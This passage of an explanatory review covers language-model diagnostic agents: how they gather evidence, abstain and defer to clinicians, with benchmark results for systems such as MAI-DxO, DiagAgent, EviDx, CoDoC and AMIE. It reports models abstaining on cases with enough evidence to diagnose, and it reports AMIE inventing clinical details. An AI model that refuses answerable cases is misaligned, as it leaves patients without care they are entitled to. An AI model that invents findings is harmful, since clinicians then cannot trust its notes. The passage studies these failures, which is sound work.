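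The newer models corrected a much larger share of their early errors. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six and Opus 4.6 seven of eight, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14. The samples are small, but these results are evidence against the researchers' view that larger and newer models alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

The models' written reasoning was a poor guide to whether they had enough evidence. On a clinical reasoning rubric, 91% of the reasoning texts scored as good quality. A reviewer who read only a model's explanation could easily miss that it had never requested the genetic results.

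### Separating the questioner from the diagnostician

One remedy is to give the two jobs to separate agents. In REFINE, Long and colleagues' system, a collector questions the patient and orders tests until it decides to stop. A second agent organises the findings, a third proposes a diagnosis, and a fourth, the verifier, checks whether the findings support it. If they don't, the verifier lists what is missing and sends the case back to the collector.

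Long and colleagues also tested a simpler method with no verifier. It collects evidence, summarises it, and then diagnoses from the summary. The table shows the share of correct diagnoses, again averaged over the five sources.

| Model | One agent | Collect, summarise, diagnose | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 40.7% | 51.0% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 32.2% | 37.6% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.3% | 24.1% | 26.6% |

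The simpler method, which has no sufficiency check, produced nearly all of GPT-5-mini's improvement. REFINE collected more of the facts (56.4% against 51.9%), but they hardly changed the model's accuracy. The other two models scored 1.8 and 2.5 points higher with REFINE than with the simpler method, a modest gain for a system that adds a verifier and repeated returns to earlier stages.

A mixed team with Qwen2.5-7B as the collector and GPT-5-mini in the other three roles did better, reaching 58.2% accuracy, slightly above GPT-5 alone. With the roles swapped, accuracy was 27.1%. GPT-5-mini seems to have used the evidence well but collected too little of it, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small, inexpensive model, made up for that by continuing to request more.

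### MAI-DxO

Microsoft's MAI-DxO is the best-known system for choosing tests. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a 2025 preprint, describes its first version and the benchmark used to test it, which contains 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI system being tested starts with a short case summary, and a "gatekeeper" model reveals other findings only when asked. The benchmark measures accuracy and the estimated cost of visits and tests.

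In MAI-DxO, a language model plays a panel of five doctors:

- One keeps a ranked list of the possible diagnoses.
- One chooses the tests that would best separate them.
- One argues against the leading diagnosis and looks for evidence that would overturn it.
- One objects to expensive tests that would add little.
- One checks the panel's work for errors.

The panel then asks questions, orders tests or gives a diagnosis. After each result, it updates the list and starts again. This comes close to weighing information against price, but the panel does it through discussion rather than a formula.

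| 2025 preprint | Correct diagnosis | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3 | 80% | About $2,400 |

With the same underlying model, the panel improved accuracy by only one or two percentage points but cut the cost by about 70%. A version set up for the highest accuracy reached 85.5%.

*Science* published a newer version of the study on 22 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the difficult cases correctly. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

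The emergency result may matter more for everyday practice. The journal's cases are so unusual that a hospital would normally give them to specialists, but the study compared MAI-DxO with individual generalists. A general physician who scores 36% on such cases would often sensibly refer the patient.

According to 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the study's data show that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models and that the panel added to it. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 gave the best results. That fits the 2025 figures, in which o3 alone was nearly as accurate as the full system.

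News reports differ on the savings. EconoTimes reports that a cost-saving version was 81% accurate on the difficult cases, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with. 凤凰网 puts the cost at a third to a half of the physicians'. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) also reports that the system's work-ups cost less than the doctors', but gives no figure. These are all estimates from simulated cases, not savings measured in hospitals.

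The difficult cases also can't show how often MAI-DxO would over-test. Every patient in them has a disease worth publishing, so when the system looks for a rare condition, there is usually one to find. In a clinic where most patients have minor complaints, the same approach to testing could produce many false positives.

### DiagAgent

MAI-DxO relies on instructions to make an existing model choose tests well. In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead used reinforcement learning to train a model to choose tests well. The model tries many courses of action and learns from a score for each.

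This kind of training needs a result for any test the model might order, but hospital records contain results only for the tests doctors ordered. The researchers therefore trained a second model, DiagGym, on 114,239 hospital records to simulate the missing results. It takes the patient's history, earlier results and final diagnosis as input and generates a plausible result for the next test. Three physicians reviewed 100 of its simulated patients, and at least two judged the results medically coherent for 95 of them.

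DiagAgent, the model in training, sees the patient's complaint and history but not the diagnosis. Its reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (correct diagnosis) + λ₂ × (relevant tests) + λ₃ × (fewer turns)

The λ values set the weight of each part. Relevant tests are those in the patient's reference work-up. A blood count and a surgical biopsy each use one turn, so this reward doesn't account for their different prices and risks.

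The table shows how different kinds of training affected a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 750 cases.

| Training | Average turns | Reference tests it ordered | Its tests that were in the reference | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 8.6% | 17.8% | 16.9% |
| Imitating past records | 8.0 | 51.0% | 37.5% | 45.3% |
| Reinforcement, rewarding diagnosis | 4.5 | 33.6% | 37.1% | 60.4% |
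| Reinforcement, also rewarding relevant tests | 5.5 | 47.3% | 46.0% | 61.5% |

Reinforcement learning produced more correct diagnoses than imitation, in fewer turns. Rewarding the model for relevant tests made it order many more of the tests in the reference but raised accuracy by only about one point. Doctors order some tests for safety or to plan treatment, so these tests may be useful even if they don't change the diagnosis. Or the simulator may make the diagnosis too easy to reach without them.

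The larger DiagAgent, with 14 billion parameters, was correct in 62.7% of these cases, about 11 points ahead of the best competing model. It averaged 6.66 turns, compared with about 2.5 for DeepSeek-v3. On 1,507 cases from other sources, its lead over Claude Sonnet 4 was much smaller, 63.8% to 60.1%.

DiagAgent also had an advantage in both comparisons, because the test results came from the simulator it had trained in. In a separate evaluation on real records, the researchers gave it the tests the doctors had ordered and their results, and it diagnosed 87.9% of the 750 cases correctly. Gathering the evidence still seems harder than diagnosing from it, even for a model trained to gather it.

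One failed case shows why the reward should account for delay. A woman with unstable circulation had a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, in which a pregnancy outside the womb causes internal bleeding. DiagAgent ordered a pregnancy test and an ultrasound and made the right diagnosis, but it did not start emergency resuscitation or alert the surgeons. Qiu and colleagues point out that they trained it only to diagnose. But an unstable patient needs treatment during testing, so a system that plans only the tests could do harm.

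### EviDx

MAI-DxO and DiagAgent each use a single process to choose the tests and decide when to stop. *EviDx* (Zeng, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) separates the two decisions. A "diagnostician" model chooses what to request from the patient's record or the medical literature, and reports a probability for each diagnosis at every step. When it tries to finish, a second component, the observer, either allows this or sends it back for more evidence, but doesn't choose the next test.

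The observer allows a diagnosis only if two conditions hold:

- The entropy of the diagnostician's probabilities is below a limit.
- The diagnostician has opened more than a minimum share of the sections in the patient's record.

Both conditions become easier to meet as the case goes on, and a cap on the number of steps prevents an endless loop.

In one example, a small model, Ministral3-8B, was investigating bleeding from the bowel. A normal scan had misled it, and it tried to finish with an entropy of 1.16, above the limit of 1.15. It had also opened too little of the record, only 35%. The observer sent it back, and after reviewing more of the record it correctly diagnosed Meckel's diverticulum, a small pouch in the bowel wall present from birth. If its entropy had been slightly lower, only the check on how much of the record it had opened would have stopped it.

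Zeng and colleagues tested seven models on 100 cases from each of three sources. On average across their published results, the full system was about nine points more accurate than a single model on multiple-choice diagnosis. Removing the observer reduced that gain by about 3.5 points. The observer's effect was clearly different from zero in only 3 of the 21 combinations of model and source.

Even the largest of those three effects is doubtful. The observer appeared to raise DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on one set of 100 cases from 29% to 47%, but it intervened only 21 times. Those interventions could directly account for the whole gain only if nearly all of them turned a wrong answer into a right one. Some of the difference is probably ordinary variation between runs, and the prompt's warning about the observer might also make the model more careful.

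The rest of EviDx's gain isn't clearly due to better evidence gathering either. The single model received the whole case at once, so it already had all the patient information. EviDx had to request that information but could also search the medical literature, which may explain much of its advantage.

Separating the two decisions is still a sensible design because developers can test and improve each one separately. But the observer's current rules are weak. The first relies on the model's own probabilities, and the second gives the same credit for opening an irrelevant section as the one with the critical result. A better observer would check whether any missing result could still change the decision.

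### How the simulators differ from a clinic

In nearly all of these experiments, test results arrive immediately. A model can order a culture that takes two days in a real laboratory and use the result on its next turn. OncoRounds is a partial exception because it holds some results back until later rounds. In that study, 15.2% of the models' requests were for items that were not yet available.

Simulated patients are also more reliable than real ones, who forget, misunderstand the question or hide things that embarrass them. In Long and colleagues' benchmark, the patient answers from a list of facts, gives at most two at a time and admits uncertainty when no fact fits the question. Dominic King of Microsoft AI criticised multiple-choice tests in a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, saying "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary", but Microsoft's own benchmark still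 starts with a short summary of the case.

Simulators also don't model the queue for tests. An extra scan for one patient can delay a scan for someone sicker, and the scan's price in dollars poorly reflects that delay. A system that looks efficient when it handles one simulated patient at a time could still overload a busy department.

Invented results may also make a test look more useful than it is. DiagGym is given the diagnosis before it generates a result, and the gatekeeper in the 2025 Microsoft study generated plausible findings for tests that the published case didn't mention. If such results fit the disease more neatly than real ones do, a model could learn to rely on a single scan that sometimes misses the disease in a hospital.

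Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. EconoTimes reports that patients will interact with the system while researchers compare its assessments with those of physicians working independently. The study will focus on triage in emergency waiting rooms, where patients have had few tests, so it should show more about how well the system questions people than how well it orders tests.

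## Abstaining and deferring to a clinician

When a system can't get the evidence it needs for a diagnosis, it can abstain or defer to a clinician. Either way, it needs a rule for deciding which cases to diagnose itself.

### Selective prediction

The simplest rule is selective prediction, in which the system diagnoses a case only if its confidence score reaches a cut-off. It is evaluated by its coverage, which is the share of cases the system diagnoses, and its error rate, which is the share of those diagnoses that are wrong.

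The table shows an invented system with 1,000 patients.

| Cut-off | Diagnoses given | Coverage | Wrong diagnoses given | Error rate | Correct diagnoses withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% | 200 | 20% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 800 | 80% | 112 | 14% | 112 |
| 0.7 | 600 | 60% | 54 | 9% | 254 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 30% | 12 | 4% | 512 |

Raising the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.9 prevents 42 wrong diagnoses but withholds another 258 correct ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to the patients without a diagnosis. If a doctor sees them within the hour, they lose little.

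The trade works only if correct diagnoses tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. If the score had nothing to do with accuracy, the error rate would stay near 20% at every cut-off, and a higher cut-off would only leave more patients without an answer.

In one of the *MediQ* (2024) prompts, the model rates its confidence on a scale with written definitions, where "very confident" means there is enough evidence to eliminate every other answer. This is close to a sufficiency check because the definition refers to the evidence, though the model still has to judge whether that evidence is enough.

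### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past cases to set the cut-off. Instead of one diagnosis, it produces a set of diagnoses that should include the right one a chosen share of the time. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, applied it to medical exam questions with a target of 90%. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. Set aside some cases with known answers. Machcha and colleagues used 30% of their questions.
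2. For each case, subtract the probability that the model gave to the correct answer from 1. A high result means the model thought the correct answer unlikely.
3. Find the limit that 90% of these results do not exceed, with a small adjustment for the number of cases.
4. For a new case, calculate the same number for every possible answer and keep the answers that are within the limit.

Suppose the limit is 0.85, so the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. If a model gives the breathless woman a 60% chance of a lung clot, 25% of pneumonia, 10% of heart failure and 5% of a panic attack, the set contains the clot and pneumonia. A system could diagnose when the set contains only one diagnosis, and otherwise abstain or look for evidence that distinguishes between those in the set.

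The sets are guaranteed to include the correct answer at least 90% of the time on average, provided the new cases come from the same population as the old ones. This holds even for a poor model, but its sets may be too large to be useful. With a step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o answered 67% of one group of questions correctly, yet its sets averaged 5.71 answers, apparently every option available. It had probably put nearly all its probability on one answer even when that answer was wrong, so only sets containing every option could reach the 90% target.

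Even if the sets include the right diagnosis for 90% of patients on average, they can do much worse for some groups. For example, if one patient in ten has a rare disease, the sets could include the right diagnosis for only 45% of those patients and 95% of the rest, and the average would still be 90%.

The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to cases where the set contains a single diagnosis. Among 1,000 patients, up to about 100 sets may omit the correct diagnosis. If 300 sets contain one diagnosis and all 100 of those errors are among them, a third of the diagnoses the system gives will be wrong.

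The most serious limitation for evidence-sufficiency checks is that the guarantee requires new cases to be like the cases used to set the threshold. If a developer sets the threshold using complete records, the guarantee no longer holds for patients whose tests are missing. It also fails if the patient's disease isn't on the list of possible diagnoses.

### Offering the model a way out

MedAbstain, a benchmark by Machcha and colleagues, tests whether models abstain when a question lacks important information. It uses 1,007 questions from MedQA and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions. Each question has four versions: the original, one with an added "abstain" option, one from which GPT-4.1-mini has removed the most informative clue, and one with both changes.

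The table shows how often five of the models abstained on the AMBOSS questions when they had the option and were given a step-by-step prompt without examples.

| Model | Complete question | Clue removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.4% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.9% | 21.4% |
| Phi-4 | 2.3% | 7.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 3.0% |

All five models abstained more often when the clue was missing, but by at most ten percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B abstained often on these questions, but it also abstained on more than half of the complete ones.

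The published AMBOSS tables list 0% abstention for all four GPT models in every condition. This may be a recording error, because several other results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are identical for the complete and altered questions.

Machcha and colleagues conclude that offering an abstain option raises a model's uncertainty far more than removing a clue does. But they measure uncertainty by the size of the model's conformal sets, and the abstain option adds one more answer that each set could include. The pattern also has exceptions. When GPT-4.1 answered without step-by-step reasoning, removing the clue enlarged its sets by 0.87 answers, while adding the option enlarged them by only 0.30.

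The researchers also had annotators check 50 questions answered by Qwen models. Of 49 altered questions, the annotators thought a clinician would abstain on 38, and the model abstained on only 5 of those. It also abstained on 2 of the 11 questions they thought a clinician could still answer.

This is a small sample, and the prompt discouraged abstaining. It told the models that exactly one option was correct and asked them to make their best effort to select it.

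Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, gave models a clearer reason to abstain. Their benchmark, MedQAbstain, removes the correct answer from medical exam questions, adds an "I abstain" option, and presents abstaining as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences. The models still rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question and left them with no information about a patient.

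The wording of the abstention option also matters. *CLEAR* (2026) compared "None of the above", "I don't know" and "I need assistance" in 17 models, and found them less cautious with "I don't know" than with "None of the above", so abstention rates from benchmarks with different wordings are hard to compare. When the option was "None of the above", most of the models in *CLEAR* abstained more with step-by-step reasoning, but such reasoning made little difference in MedAbstain.

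### Abstaining on the wrong cases

A high abstention rate is useful only if the model abstains on the right cases. Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Diagnose*, tested this with Safe-Psych, a benchmark of 1,048 anonymised notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania. Two psychiatrists judged whether each note supported a diagnosis, and a third settled their disagreements. About 9% of the notes were insufficient for a diagnosis.

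In one experiment, the models saw the whole note and had instructions to diagnose only if the information was sufficient, and otherwise to abstain. These are the averages over five runs for four of the models:

| Model | Abstained on insufficient notes | Abstained on sufficient notes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 21% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 76% | 58% |
| Med42-8B | 8% | 5% |

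Each model abstained more often on the insufficient notes. But across the benchmark, models that abstained more on insufficient notes generally also abstained more on sufficient ones. Much of Mistral's apparent caution was a tendency to abstain whether or not the note was sufficient.

If 90 of 1,000 notes were insufficient, GPT-5.4 would abstain on about 159 notes, of which only 27 would be insufficient. Mistral would abstain on about 599, of which 68 would be insufficient. If a hospital sent every abstention to a psychiatrist, most of those notes would already support a diagnosis.

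The proportion might be better in practice, because Presacan and colleagues chose the longest notes from about 6,000 candidates, and these were probably more complete than usual. The rates in the first column are also uncertain because they are based on fewer than 100 insufficient notes.

The researchers also revealed the notes one section at a time, starting with the presenting symptoms. When the prompt asked only for a diagnosis, GPT-5.4 requested more information in about a quarter of the cases where the psychiatrists thought the first section was too little. Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral did so in more than half of those cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Med42 in fewer than 10%.

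A prompt that told the models to ask for missing information greatly reduced premature diagnoses and produced more diagnoses at the right time. It also left many patients with no diagnosis. Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash a larger reasoning budget didn't solve this. At the largest budget, it still abstained on 71.4% of the cases that had enough evidence for a diagnosis.

Deferring to a clinician can still be right when the evidence is sufficient, if the system often misinterprets that evidence. When GPT-5.4 did diagnose, it matched the psychiatrists' diagnostic category only 60% of the time.

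### Learning to defer: CoDoC

A learning-to-defer system estimates whether it or the clinician is more likely to be right about a particular case. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes an early medical example, CoDoC, which Google researchers developed for breast cancer and tuberculosis screening.

CoDoC works alongside an existing AI that gives each image a score from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease). A small separate program, the deferral model, takes only this score as input. To train it, the developers need the AI's score, the clinician's opinion, and the true diagnosis (from a biopsy, for example) for each past case.

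For each score, the deferral model estimates how the clinicians performed compared with the AI. It defers if:

λ × (gain in sensitivity from deferring) + (1 − λ) × (gain in specificity from deferring) > 0

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much finding disease matters compared with avoiding false alarms. Either gain can be negative.

Suppose the AI reports cancer only at scores above 0.5. At a score of 0.45, it misses every cancer, while radiologists catch some, so deferring is usually better. At 0.01, there are hardly any cancers to catch and radiologists would raise some false alarms, so accepting the AI's answer is better. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) likewise illustrates CoDoC deferring at intermediate scores and accepting the AI's answer at very low and very high ones.

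Cancers are rare in screening, which makes these estimates unreliable. The UK data used to train the deferral model contained 243 cancers among 12,169 cases, so several cut-offs could fit the data equally well. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores.

The researchers then tested it on mammograms from 25,856 women in England, where two readers normally examine each mammogram and a third opinion may settle disagreements.

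| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers, with a third opinion if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

In the last two rows, CoDoC passed difficult cases to the same two-reader process. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives than with two readers alone, and 66% less work for clinicians. Calculated from the rounded specificities in the table, the reduction in false positives is about a fifth.

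For tuberculosis, CoDoC improved three of five commercial AI systems. For the other two, the researchers showed that no deferral rule based on the AI's score could have helped significantly. Deferring helps only if clinicians are right about some of the cases the AI gets wrong, and if those cases can be identified from the score.

All these results come from historical data, in which the clinicians gave their opinions during normal work on both easy and difficult images. If they saw only the difficult ones, they might do better because they would have more time, or worse because the work would be more tiring.

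CoDoC also does not check whether evidence is missing. In mammography, the clinician and the AI judge the same image, whereas a doctor's main advantage with the breathless woman is being able to examine her legs.

### Handing over every case: guardrailed AMIE

Another approach is to have the system collect evidence and leave every diagnosis to a clinician. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes such a version of AMIE, Google's medical conversation system, built using Gemini 2.0 Flash. This "guardrailed" AMIE questions patients by text chat but is not allowed to give them a diagnosis or a treatment plan.

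It works through three phases:

1. It takes a history until it has enough information for a first list of possible diagnoses.
2. It asks questions that help to separate these diagnoses until it is confident in the list.
3. It summarises the conversation, and the patient can correct or add to it.

A limit on the number of turns can also end either of the first two phases. Throughout, a second agent checks each reply for individual medical advice and rewrites it if necessary. AMIE then writes a structured note with its proposed diagnosis and plan and drafts a message to the patient. A supervising physician can edit both before sending the message, or ask for a follow-up consultation instead.

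The researchers tested this with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, a group of early-career primary care physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants took histories under the same restrictions. The supervising physicians didn't know who had taken each history.

| Result | Guardrailed AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
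|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Supervisor approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Favourable rating for overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

AMIE did better than both groups on diagnosis and overall quality, but Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates how well the clinicians can perform. The clinicians had no training in this unusual way of working, and doctors normally discuss possible diagnoses with patients as they go.

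The supervisors' edits, however, improved the diagnoses in only 4 of AMIE's 60 cases and made them worse in 13. Independent physicians rated the supervisors' decisions favourably in only half the cases.

The researchers suggest that supervisors and raters may have wanted different things from a note, such as brevity or details for billing. They also found that supervisors consistently corrected details AMIE had invented. Still, the study provides little evidence that a physician's review improves the diagnosis itself.

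Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing AMIE's work than a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study. In interviews, the supervisors wanted more ways to contact the patient directly, which a physician needs when a critical finding is missing.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version of AMIE, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with real patients. It questioned 100 adults before their urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic, keeping a running list of information gaps and using it to choose questions. It did tell patients about possible diagnoses, which they could then discuss with their doctor.

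A physician watched every conversation live and never had to stop one. The final diagnosis was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 90% of cases and in the top three in 75%. But the doctors received the list before the appointment, so it may have influenced the diagnoses they recorded. The clinic had also ruled out emergencies beforehand, and the study excluded mental health complaints.

### What deferral needs from the clinician

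Deferral works only if a clinician is available. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chat service from the health company Alan, in which a general practitioner must rate every reply within 15 minutes. That catches mistakes quickly but limits how many patients the service can handle. ASHABot, which answers questions from community health workers in India, needs less staff time because it passes only the questions it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. This saves time only if the system correctly identifies those questions, and Safe-Psych's results show that this can be unreliable.

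The clinician also has to know what is missing. Guardrailed AMIE's notes have sections for the patient's account, the measurements, the assessment and the plan, but none for questions that AMIE didn't ask. On average, AMIE covered 64.2% of the warning signs that the scenario writers considered important. If a note doesn't mention a warning sign, the supervising clinician has to read the whole conversation to find out whether the patient denied it. A list of unknown findings, with the reason each is unknown, would make these gaps much easier to check.

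Finally, the clinician has to give the system's guess the right weight when judging the case. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance*, report that clinicians often misjudge how much to rely on AI second opinions. Guardrailed AMIE may add to this problem because its supervisors see a proposed diagnosis before forming their own.

A safer screen would show the findings and the gaps first, and reveal the system's diagnosis only after the clinician had entered one. This also matters for CoDoC, because its estimates depend on how clinicians performed when they read the images without its help. A hospital that shows clinicians the AI's score can't assume they will perform the same way.

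## Routing back, abstaining and deferring compared

Few experiments let one system choose between diagnosing, getting more evidence and calling in a clinician. ClinicalAgents, for example, recovered from many wrong first hypotheses by returning to earlier stages, but its developers did not compare this with giving the same cases to a doctor. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) made the most direct comparison so far, testing three models on the same patients in October 2026.

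### Three models and one permitted question

The patients come from DDXPlus, a set of computer-generated cases with symptoms, medical history and a known diagnosis. Yang and Wu took 50 cases covering 49 conditions and showed each one with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its evidence, which made 200 evidence states. For each state, the test went like this:

1. The model sees the findings revealed so far and a list of possible diagnoses. It has to diagnose, ask for more information or defer. The prompt doesn't reveal whether any evidence is hidden.
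2. If the model asks, it sees the questions whose answers are still hidden in this patient's record and picks one.
3. The software adds the recorded answer, and the model then has to diagnose or defer.

The researchers did not show the models the list of questions until step 2, because a model that saw it earlier could have told from the list that evidence was missing, without judging the findings. The table shows what each model did in step 1.

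| Model | Diagnosed | Asked | Deferred | Asked when nothing was left to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% | 25 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% | 3 of 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% | 1 of 50 |

At least two models disagreed in 137 of the 200 states. Even when the models were shown all the evidence, they disagreed in 37 of 50. Some of the disagreement may come from the settings, since the researchers switched off GPT's reasoning but left the other two models on their defaults.

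Qwen had no way to detect that nothing was left to ask, and a doctor might also have wanted more information than these thin records contain. But when the researchers limited Qwen to diagnosing or abstaining, it diagnosed 44 of the 50 complete cases, 35 of them correctly. The option to ask seems to have kept it from diagnosing many cases it could have solved.

### Why asking did not make Qwen better overall

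Yang and Wu tested whether Qwen's questions were useful by replacing each one with a random question from the same list, which gave 105 pairs.

| After one answer | Qwen's own question | Random question |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a diagnosis | 67.6% | 57.1% |
| Gave a correct diagnosis | 43.8% | 38.1% |
| Share of its diagnoses that were correct | 64.8% | 66.7% |

Qwen's own questions led to 6 more correct diagnoses and 5 more wrong ones than randomly drawn questions did. Both increases could be due to chance. In 24 pairs, the random draw picked the same question as Qwen, which makes any real difference harder to detect. But in the other 81, if a deferral ranks between a correct diagnosis and a wrong one, Qwen's question led to a better outcome 16 times and a worse one 16 times.

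The researchers also compared Qwen's results with those of the version that could only diagnose or abstain.

| Outcome in 200 states | Diagnose or abstain | Diagnose, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| Abstained | 63 | Not an option |
| Deferred | Not an option | 67 |
| Asked when nothing was left to ask | Not an option | 25 |

With the extra options, Qwen avoided 14 of the simpler version's 32 wrong diagnoses, either by getting the case right or by deferring, but it also lost 43 of the 105 correct ones. The total number of wrong diagnoses fell only from 32 to 30 because Qwen made new mistakes. At most 18 of the 30 were left from the original 32, so at least 12 were in states where the simpler version had been right or had abstained.

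Asking for more evidence looks worse when the results are split by how much evidence was available. In the 150 states with evidence still hidden, Qwen made 28 wrong diagnoses with the extra options and 23 without them. In the 50 complete states, it made 2 with them and 9 without. The whole reduction therefore came from cases with no evidence left to fetch, and half of those cases ended in a question that nobody could answer.

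An extra answer appears to have made Qwen more willing to diagnose without making its diagnoses more reliable. This resembles the coverage bias that Watanabe and colleagues found, in which models treat more information as enough. The one-question limit probably made the problem worse. When Qwen started with a quarter of a patient's evidence, most of the evidence was usually still hidden after one answer, and Qwen then had to diagnose or give up the case.

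### Why this is a weak test of routing back

A real workflow can go back several times, and to different stages. Here the model got one answer about symptoms or history, with no scan to reread and no laboratory test to order. The system in *MedClarify* (2026) could ask several questions. The paper reports that choosing follow-up questions by how much information they were expected to provide improved accuracy on incomplete cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with both answering immediately and choosing questions without that calculation. The questions helped most when laboratory or imaging results were missing.

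In other ways, Yang and Wu's test was too easy. The model chose questions from a ready-made list instead of working out what was missing. Every question had an immediate, truthful answer, and asking carried no penalty.

DDXPlus also doesn't record the right action in each state, so Yang and Wu could not tell a sensible deferral from a needless one. Researchers can collect such labels. In Safe-Psych, by Presacan and colleagues, two psychiatrists agreed in 90.4% of cases on whether a note supported a diagnosis. Where both thought it did, they agreed in 94.1% of cases on the earliest section that was sufficient. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) labels each primary care case as safe to manage there or in need of a specialist, so it can score whether a referral was right. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) proposes using patients who withhold information by design and a score that weights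 missed emergencies and needless referrals differently.

### Stopping, testing or deferring with real emergency records

*Safe to Stop?* (Wu and Rus, 2026) uses records from 1,834 real emergency visits for abdominal pain, with nine possible diagnoses. Its system, CROS, works alongside a copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained on similar cases. After each result, CROS estimates the risk that Qwen's current diagnosis is wrong. If the risk is low enough, CROS accepts the diagnosis. Otherwise, it lets Qwen order another test, up to a limit. If the risk is still too high at the limit, CROS defers.

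The table compares three ways of stopping on 367 patients.

| Stopping rule | Wrong, among diagnoses given | Coverage | Tests per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen decides, no deferral | 30.8% | 100% | 1.53 |
| Qwen's highest diagnosis probability, with deferral | 18.5% | 78.2% | 0.00 |
| CROS | 16.9% | 78.8% | 0.68 |

Most of the improvement comes from deferring about a fifth of the patients. The rule in the middle row ordered essentially no tests and came within two points of CROS, a gap that could easily be due to chance with this number of patients.

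More testing did not reliably help Qwen. When the researchers made it continue testing, its error rate was 28.3% with the history alone, 27.5% after one test and 34.3% after the full work-up. The records more often lacked results for the later tests, and Qwen, a small model from 2024, may also have been confused by the extra material. *ActiveMedAgent* (2026) reports that exhaustive evidence could similarly distract models that read medical images.

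Wu and Rus call their results exploratory because they had looked at the evaluation data while developing the method. The version of CROS in the table met its targets in only six of 20 other splits of the development data. The results are still useful evidence against assuming that another test is safer than a handover.

### What each move costs

Whether to go back for missing evidence depends on the harm a wrong diagnosis would do, the burden of handing the case over, and the chance of getting the evidence. The example below uses invented numbers to show how these factors combine.

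Suppose a wrong diagnosis counts as a loss of 100 units and the model is right 70% of the time. Diagnosing now then gives an average loss of 30 units. Deferring to a clinician gives an average loss of 23 units, with 15 from the clinician's errors and 8 from the clinician's time and the wait.

Routing back costs 5 for the attempt. If the evidence arrives, the model is right 90% of the time, which adds 10. If it doesn't, the system defers, which adds 23. With q as the chance of getting the evidence:

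cost of routing back = 5 + 10q + 23(1 − q) = 28 − 13q

Routing back has a lower cost than deferring, which costs 23, when q is above 5/13, or about 38%. If q is 60%, routing back costs 20.2 and has the lowest cost of the options. If q is 20%, it costs 25.4, so the system should defer straight away.

If the diagnosis depends on two missing items and the system has an independent 60% chance of getting each, its chance of getting both is only 36%. That is too low even before counting the resources a second search would use. A designer who estimates the chance for each item separately could easily miss this.

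The model also has to use the evidence well. If its accuracy rose only to 80%, the expected cost of a diagnosis after a successful search would be 20. Adding 5 for the search brings the total to 25, compared with 23 for deferring, so routing back would be worse even if the search always succeeded. With these costs, the model has to be right more than 82% of the time after the evidence arrives. Qwen was right in about 65% of the diagnoses it gave after asking a question.

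### Urgency and the wait for a clinician

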